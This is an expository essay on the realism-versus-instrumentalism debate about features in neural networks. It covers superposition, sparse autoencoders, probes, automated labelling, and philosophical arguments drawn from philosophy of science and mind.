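# Realism and instrumentalism about features in neural networks

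## What a feature is and what it would mean for one to be real

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it. They have stated much of what they have found in terms of features. They might say, for example, that one part of a model's internal state stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for text in Arabic script. Realists hold that such features are structure the network has, whether or not anybody looks for it. Instrumentalists hold that features are tools for predicting and controlling the network, and that these tools can work even if nothing in the network corresponds to them.

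### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small language models, including Pythia-70M, in which the activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) has 512 numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each token's activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space.

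A single coordinate is roughly a neuron. The natural first step is to look for what each neuron responds to, and this sometimes works. Some vision models, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves. In language models, a neuron more often responds to a mix of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers usually call such a neuron "polysemantic".

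A feature could also be a direction in the space of activations, defined by a fixed weight for each neuron. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding the results measures how far an activation points along that direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to encode words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. In its weak form, some features are directions, and in its strong form, all of them are.

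### Three features in two dimensions

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if each feature had its own perpendicular direction, a layer with 512 neurons could represent at most 512 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than that by using directions that aren't all perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand.

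Suppose a layer has two neurons and must carry three features: Arabic script (A), DNA sequences (B) and legal language (C). Give them three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the arrows for whichever features are present, each scaled by its strength. A feature's readout is the activation multiplied by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and summed. Any two of the arrows have an overlap of −0.5, so each active feature adds −0.5 times its strength to the readouts of the other two, which is called interference. A ReLU, the common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes some of it.

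| Features present | Activation | Raw readouts (A, B, C) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only one feature present, recovery is perfect. With two, the recovered strengths are wrong, and a weak feature next to a strong one disappears. With all three at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and no readout could distinguish that input from one with no features. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Arabic script, DNA and legal language are good candidates because they rarely appear in the same sentence. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, even though each arrow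 represents a single feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. Once each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their arrows forming a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces can fit far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't settle that question, because two perfectly perpendicular features will also make every neuron look mixed if their arrows sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

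### Probes

The simplest way to look for a direction is to train a linear probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio. The researcher picks a concept, collects inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and records the activations. The probe is a set of weights, one per neuron, fitted so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for inputs with the concept and low for the others. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth. Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained a classifier on the activations. After some preprocessing, the classifier used activations from layer 12 to sort new, unambiguous statements into true and false with 94% accuracy.

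A good probe score shows that the information is present in the network, but doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can detect a broad range of input properties even in randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. A bad score is also weaker evidence of absence than it seems. In an example they work out by hand, two rarely active features point in opposite directions along a single line. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost completely, but no linear readout captures more than half the variance of either.

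### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the directions without anyone naming concepts first. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on recorded activations from the model they want to understand.

The first half, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes a value for each of a large number of units called latents. For each latent it forms a weighted sum of the activation, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, so the value is either zero (the latent is off) or positive. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds everything up, usually with a constant offset, to give a reconstruction *x̂*. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as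 small as possible on average:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α · (sum of the latents' values)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the active latents' values. The researcher sets α.

In this example, the three arrows from before serve as both the dictionary and the encoder weights, the constants are zero, and the activation is (0.9, 0.1). The weighted sums are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. After the ReLU, only latent A is active, at 0.9, so the decoder returns (0.9, 0). The error is (0, 0.1), which has a squared length of 0.01. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 0.18 and the loss is 0.19.

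A different encoder could have turned on A at 0.96 and B at 0.12, which rebuilds the point exactly. Its penalty would be about 0.215, so the one-latent description has the lower total loss despite its error. If α is lowered to 0.02, the one-latent description has a loss of 0.028 and the exact one about 0.021, so the exact one is now better. The activation and the dictionary haven't changed, so whether the point counts as "A" or as "A with a little B" depends on the α the researcher chose. Instrumentalists will see this as some evidence for their view. A realist can reply that some settings of α may simply be wrong, as a microscope can be out of focus.

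Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Shi and colleagues report that later dictionaries reach 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter are ever active. Researchers also set the dictionary size before training, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. Few latents are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined dictionaries with fewer than 60 active at a time. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a chosen number of the largest values.

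A dictionary never reconstructs the activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with reconstructions from their main dictionary of 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. They preferred a crude encoder because a more powerful algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model itself cannot access, and that structure would not explain how the model works.

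### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE produces numbered latents with no meanings attached. There can be millions of them, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model. The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built first runs ten million tokens of text through the model being studied and records where each latent is active. An "explainer" model then sees 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens highlighted and writes a phrase that fits them. This costs about $200 per million latents. Finally, a "scorer" model gets the phrase and fresh excerpts, and uses only the phrase to predict where the latent is active in them.

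The labels vary widely in accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five from one dictionary, scored by the correlation between predicted and actual values. "Legal terms and court case references" scores 0.19, a label about the letter W scores 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11, which means its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. Some latents are hard to interpret from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation, though the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern.

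Even a high score may not show that a label is accurate. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored scoring runs for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing them. In these runs, a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the latent's label. The site had cut most of its positive excerpts so that the latent's strongest token was in the middle position. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code.) The labels still carried some information. On excerpts without this cue, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.331 when it was given the real labels and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

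Newer methods try to label latents without relying only on example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a latent from its direction alone. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), AI agents propose rival labels and test them on prompts written for that purpose.

### Vehicle and content

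So far "feature" has referred to two things, and the literature constantly switches between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is whatever inside the system does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. On a map, for example, a blue line is the vehicle and the river it represents is the content.

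The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of shifts between senses of "feature". One well-known paper states that "features are connected by weights", which can be true only of vehicles. It also mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are contents, since heads belong to dogs. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), uses three senses in one paragraph. It first describes features as properties encoded in neurons, then calls a curve detector a feature, and then describes features as directions in activation space.

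Elhage and colleagues tried to define "feature". Their first candidate, any function of the input, is too broad, because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Their second, a property that humans understand, excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered that biologists haven't. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit this is slightly circular. It also defines what is represented in terms of what would represent it in a different, larger network.

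The question "is this feature real?" changes meaning depending on whether "feature" refers to the content or the vehicle. In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, for example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is on. Nobody doubts that the content, Arabic script, is real. The vehicle is a direction spread over the layer, with sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The dispute is over whether that direction is a part of the network and whether it stands for Arabic script. Where the two senses might be confused, the following chapters use "direction" or "latent" for the vehicle and "concept" for the content.

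### Electrons, centres of gravity, constellations

Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They say they are agnostic, but add that finding similar features in separately trained models suggests "some existence beyond individual models".

The same argument has come up about other things in science. Nobody sees an electron, but most physicists believe that electron theory works because electrons exist and did so before anyone had the theory. Engineers use a crane's centre of gravity to calculate when it will tip over, and two competent engineers will get the same answer, yet the centre of gravity is not a piece of the crane. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used centres of gravity as a model for his account of belief. Constellations depend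 more on convention. Sailors steered by Orion, but its stars lie at very different distances from the Earth, and a culture that groups them differently is not mistaken about the sky.

*Realism* about features holds that they are structure the network has independently of the method used to describe it, just as electrons exist independently of how physicists describe them. *Instrumentalism* treats features as tools for prediction and control, and keeps the word because it is useful in practice, whether or not features exist in the network. Instrumentalists can still reject some descriptions of features as wrong, since a useful tool can also be precise, as a centre of gravity is. *Eliminativism* goes further and holds that there are no features, and that a good account of the network will eventually replace the word with something better, as chemistry dropped phlogiston, the substance that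 early chemists thought burning things gave off.

Much of the talking past each other in this debate comes from conflating three questions: whether a direction exists, whether the network uses it, and whether it is the one correct unit of description. The toy example shows how they differ. Take the direction (0, 1), which is the second neuron. It exists trivially, as does every vector in the plane. It is also informative, since DNA increases activation along it and legal language decreases it, so a probe trained to tell the two apart would find this direction and do very well.

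In one sense, the network clearly uses the direction (0, 1), because setting the second neuron to zero changes the output. When DNA is present at strength 1, this intervention lowers the readout for DNA from 1 to 0.25 and raises the readout for legal language from 0 to 0.25. But (0, 1) is not one of the three features the network was meant to store, and no readout uses it alone, so a direction can have a causal effect and still be the wrong unit. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction when they grade claims about features. They require separate evidence that a decoder can read a feature's value, that intervening on the feature changes behaviour, and that a method has recovered the right direction.

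In the toy example, the question about units has a correct answer because the three features came before the arrows. No trained language model comes with a list of its features. Researchers often write as if one existed, speaking of "ground truth" features or of carving a network at its joints, and Williams and colleagues argue that they have not justified this assumption. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A body has all of them, and they choose the level that suits what they want to explain. If networks are similar, two dictionaries that divide the same activations differently need not conflict. Someone who accepts this can still be a modest realist, holding that the network has and uses the directions in both dictionaries. A more ambitious realist also claims that one set of units is correct, and must explain what makes it so.

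## The realist case: features are the units the network computes with

Realism about features began in its ambitious form with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that weights connect them into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable algorithm. Olah and colleagues modelled these claims on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells. Schwann was right that the cell is the unit of living things, but badly wrong to claim that cells form the way crystals do. Olah and colleagues wanted their own claims to be strong enough that they could also turn out wrong. They meant the claims partly as advice about how to look at a network, which an instrumentalist could accept.

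Their best evidence came from a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons show curves, and when the researchers rotate a photograph, one detector stops firing as the next starts. An instrumentalist can treat these results as successful predictions, but the evidence from the weights is harder to treat that way. The connections from earlier, cruder curve detectors are laid out in the shape of a curve, and later neurons for circles and spirals take the detectors as input. The researchers also set the weights of replacement detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. They admit that they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do.

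Neurons in language models are rarely this tidy, so realists moved from neurons to directions. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to store concepts along directions because a neuron computes a weighted sum and can pick out such a concept in one step, while a nonlinear code would take extra layers to unpack. They pictured a real network as a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, so they defined features by what a larger network would do. For their toy network, they went further and called superposition the "ground truth" rather than a useful interpretation.

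### A no-miracles argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that realism is the only view on which the success of science isn't a miracle. A version for features runs as follows:

1. If the superposition hypothesis is true, activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, so a method that searches for such sums should find interpretable directions.
2. Researchers tried such a method, and it found them.
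3. When researchers plant known features in artificial data, the method recovers them.
4. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if networks had no features.

The prediction was only partly new. Elhage and colleagues proposed dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, about a year before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries. But Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that others had already found interpretable structure by assuming something like superposition. They also proposed training networks without superposition, in the hope that each neuron would respond to a single feature. This failed when Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, because the neurons still responded to mixtures of features.

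They explain why with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, so a mixed neuron isn't always a sign of clean features in superposition.

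The second premise has better support. An SAE's training doesn't depend on what later parts of the network do with the activations. Yet when Bricken and colleagues removed the contribution of their Arabic-script latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained a second network from a different random starting point, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's. Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet extended the method to a large model and produced a latent that made it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

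The structure could instead come from the text. The blog post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* imagines a model trained without Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations for Wikipedia pages might still find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because the latent helps compress those activations, even though the model never learned the concept. The post therefore proposes that features should be recognisable from the weights. A researcher given five real directions and five invented ones should be able to tell which are real without consulting the dataset. The curve detectors nearly meet this standard. The Arabic latent's effect on the output is weaker evidence of the same kind.

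The premise about planted features is the weakest. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that earlier tests typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. They planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE of exactly the right size. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic test, where a few features were common and most were rare, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

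Other simulations have produced similar results. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 sparse autoencoder fits on data in which some features tend to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the full dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that full recovery generally requires extremely sparse features.

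These results weaken the no-miracles argument, which works only if a method is unlikely to succeed without finding the truth. In these tests, SAEs often reconstructed the data well while missing most of the true directions. The results don't count against features themselves, which were built into the data.

### A network whose variables are known

Realists have a better case that doesn't involve SAEs. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned modular addition, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 113. The network places each number on a circle, as a cosine and a sine, and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

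A clock face shows the idea, with 12 in place of 113 and 30 degrees for each hour. To add 8 and 7, take the angles 240° and 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give:

cosine: (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sine: (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1

This is the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The score is 1 for 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9. The real network uses several circles with different step sizes, so the right answer stands out more clearly from its neighbours.

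The sines and cosines are visible in the weights that encode the input numbers, so researchers don't have to infer them from a sample of activations. They took longer to understand how the middle layer combines them. They first checked on every possible input that the layer behaved like multiplication. One of them later guessed that it took the difference of two approximate squares, and further work found that its neurons jointly approximate a trigonometric integral. The layer's input and output variables stayed the same through these revisions, as a realist would hope.

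So at least one network has features in the full realist sense. It is unclear how far this generalises, because modular addition has a compact exact solution and most of what a language model does probably doesn't. The clearest cases are all small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The modular addition network's variables also come in pairs that trace circles, as some features in language models do, which fits poorly with the idea that each concept has a single direction.

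### Explanations inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally that a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned regularities in its training data. Learning them builds structure inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Features are the variables in that explanation, and researchers have to posit them, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

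On this view, an explanation is faithful when its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the final outputs isn't enough. A lookup table of sums modulo 113 would give all the right answers but would still not be a faithful explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

This gives interpretability a target, but it doesn't show that the target is made of features. A complete copy of the network would match its activations perfectly but explain nothing, so an explanation must also be compact. A realist also needs a reason to think there is only one such explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say in a footnote that they argue for uniqueness, but the cross-reference to the argument is broken. They also leave open whether features are directions, and they offer no argument for their conjecture that people can understand whatever matters in a network.

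### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates several claims that realists tended to make together. The weak linear representation hypothesis covers some or many features, while the strong one covers all or nearly all. A separate assumption is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and this assumption are both true, a long enough list of labelled directions describes the network completely. This is the strong feature hypothesis, and proposals to check a model's safety by listing all its features depend on it.

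Smith accepts the weak hypothesis, and the evidence for it is good. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) cites sentiment and the state of a game among the things that linear probes can read. In the game case, Li and colleagues trained a model on Othello moves and found that linear probes read the board poorly. Nanda then found that linear probes read it well when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Nanda's result was a real discovery about the model, but it also shows how hard the strong hypothesis is to refute. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, so a realist can often answer a counterexample by choosing different features.

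One of Smith's objections concerns loop counters. A program that repeats a step may count the repetitions, and a network might use a direction as such a counter. No property of the input corresponds to this counter, so someone who studied only the texts that activate the direction would probably never work out what it was.

Smith also draws on Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system can follow a rule without storing it anywhere. A chess program might move knights correctly because many small circuits together produce that behaviour, with no direction representing the rule. AlphaZero may prefer one chess move to another because a deep search favoured it, in which case the reason is spread over the whole search.

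Explaining an ability by citing a feature can also lead to a regress. Suppose a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". From this we learn something about how the network stores the result, but not how it recognised Arabic in the first place. If we explain that with another inner feature that already recognises Arabic, we then have to explain how that feature does so, and so on without end.

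Realists can answer the regress by pointing to the curve detectors. These neurons get their input from simpler line and curve detectors, in a chain that goes back to pixels, and each stage does an easier job than the next. Dennett himself defended explanations that break an intelligent system into progressively stupider parts. But this reply explains mostly by appeal to the circuit, and the feature is one of the circuit's intermediate results. Smith similarly suggests that circuits may be primary and features a residue of them.

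The loop counter is evidence against the assumption that features have single, readable meanings, but not against the claim that they are directions. A realist can count it as a feature by defining features as variables in the computation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition in terms of properties of the input, which would exclude it.

The objection from tacit representation is harder for realists to answer. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code wrapped around a network, so it doesn't show that the layers of a language model represent knowledge tacitly, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But his objection only requires that tacit representation be possible, because under the strong hypothesis all important knowledge has a corresponding direction.

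In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been confident enough to call the hypothesis wrong. He now thought the regress had probably always been fatal to any version in which each direction has a single meaning. He wrote that the view, which he also called "SAE realism", had once been extremely influential but was now much less so, and that SAEs were more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables. He found the hypothesis more defensible if it kept the directions and left open what they mean, but he remained sceptical of that version.

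### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since given a mathematical defence of a version close to that one. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths, this dictionary is the only efficient one. No other exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K directions, and any smaller one must use at least 2K for some inputs.

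Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until they need to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word to cancel the sidewalk. Likewise, the correct units for a network may be the ones that describe its activations most economically.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, dictionaries too small to recover every feature should recover the most common ones first. This would explain why dictionaries of different sizes differ, and it resembles what Korznikov and colleagues saw in their more realistic test. To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries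 trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method.

These are good results for the realist, but the proof assumes a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take such a striking conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. The condition that every combination occurs is also demanding, as an example from Smith shows. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, and encodes each object by adding one colour and one shape at fixed strengths. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each coloured shape, rebuilds every activation exactly and uses one direction per object instead of two. The theorem can't rule out this dictionary, because no object in the example is both red and blue. Many concepts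 in language also exclude each other, such as singular and plural, or past and present tense.

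## The instrumentalist case: features are useful descriptions

Instrumentalists' best model is constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) quotes him as saying that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. Such a theory can still be false, as *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* points out. A physicist can therefore use electron theory while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist. Likewise, an instrumentalist about features doesn't have to show that features don't exist.

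To apply this to networks, we have to decide what counts as observable. Van Fraassen counted only what people can perceive unaided, which for a language model would mean little more than the text it prints. It seems more natural to include activations, since a computer stores them and can display each one exactly. A dictionary then succeeds to the extent that it rebuilds the activations and helps predict what the model will do. An instrumentalist can accept that a latent's direction exists, because anyone can compute how far an activation points along it, but declines to believe that the direction is one of the network's own units and stands for, say, Arabic script.

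No dictionary is strictly adequate in van Fraassen's sense, because none reconstructs the activations perfectly. So instrumentalists about features have to settle for descriptions that are accurate enough for some purpose.

### A dictionary as a statistical model

Clothing sizes work in a similar way. Suppose the heights of a firm's customers are spread evenly between 150 and 190 cm. If the firm makes two sizes, for people of 160 and 180 cm, nobody is more than 10 cm from a size. With four sizes, for 155, 165, 175 and 185 cm, nobody is more than 5 cm away. The sizes will fit next year's customers equally well if their heights are spread the same way, and some other sets of sizes would be plainly worse. But no gap in height separates the people who wear one size from those who wear the next, and the number of sizes depends on how much variety the firm is willing to stock.

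Instrumentalists see a dictionary as a model of this kind, in which the researcher picks the number of latents just as the firm picks the number of sizes. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks was happy to call SAEs "a tool that does fancy clustering", loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. Using planted features, Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary can fit well without having the right units.

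The example of the sizes favors instrumentalism because it assumes that heights are evenly spread. If heights bunched tightly around 160 and 180 cm, two sizes would fit nearly everyone, and the division between them would be real. Realists think activations are more like these clustered heights.

### Representations as theoretical posits

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether brains contain representations. Thomson and Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. Drayson (2025) disagrees in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, arguing that if we should believe in representations at all, it is because a well-supported theory posits them.

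Some of the supposed observations come from brain scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen. Researchers infer neural activity from these changes, with the help of statistical assumptions. An electrode can record a single neuron's activity, but that activity counts as a representation only if it has content and plays the right role in guiding behaviour. To decide whether it does, researchers need a theory of what representations are.

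Manipulation raises the same problem. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that electrons are real because experimenters can spray them onto other things to change them. In one of the closest cases from neuroscience, researchers electrically stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, and the monkeys moved their eyes more often in the direction those neurons respond to most. Drayson allows that such experiments may justify belief in the neural property the researchers changed, but calling that property a representation of motion still requires a theory of content.

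Drayson limits her argument to organisms, mainly humans. Her point about scanners doesn't carry over to artificial networks, where researchers can read and change every activation exactly, but her point about content does, because a list of 512 numbers comes with no labels. Researchers who say that a direction stands for Arabic script rely on a theory of how networks store concepts and of what it takes to represent one. Her argument is weaker for vehicles, because what counts as a vehicle depends on what the system's mechanisms respond to, and researchers can sometimes check this in a network's weights, as they did with the curve detectors.

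A realist can accept Drayson's argument and still believe in features because the theory that posits them is well supported, so the argument doesn't make her an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists also need van Fraassen's claim that people can have good evidence for a theory without being obliged to believe in the unobservable things it posits.

### Are latents good tools?

If latents are useful tools, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. They trained ordinary probes on activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, and SAE probes on the latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. With plenty of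 balanced data, this practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues failed to replicate it. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way of combining information across tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

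One latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On prompts translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so the label was misleading for French text.

In a 2025 report, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals, and the final test used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team expected probes built on a few latents to transfer best. If latents approximate the features the model uses, a few of them should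 capture harmful intent and leave out accidental cues.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. Single latents couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions, AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

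The team reduced its work on SAEs and wrote that it was unclear "if such 'true concepts' even exist". It also suggested that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the successful probe picked up a mixture of many concepts. That would be a good example for instrumentalists, since the probe's direction would be very useful without being one of the network's units.

Marks didn't think these experiments tested whether SAEs find the right units. He expected that even a perfect decomposition into understandable concepts might not produce probes that transfer better, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same about their own tests. A commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful", very close but not identical to "harmful". An SAE that found that concept would do worse than a probe trained on human labels,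 though it would describe the model better.

These replies help realists more than instrumentalists. A realist can say that the true units of a network needn't make the best classifiers. An instrumentalist's only reason to keep latents is that they are useful, so poor results on useful tasks weaken the instrumentalist case more.

### Finding concepts and using them

Instrumentalists therefore have to say what latents are useful for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, suggest that SAEs are good for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, because an SAE's dictionary gives researchers a list of candidates. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead train a probe on the full activations, which contain more information than an SAE's reconstruction.

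To learn what makes readers engage with news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines and selected latents that predicted engagement. The SAE's latents had labels such as "protests or actions of dissent" and "economic inequality". Researchers can test on the headlines themselves whether mentions of protest predict engagement, so they don't have to believe that the embedding model has a unit for protest. Smith and colleagues used latents to check their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Simpler methods might have found this too, since Kantamneni and colleagues exposed similar flaws with ordinary probes.

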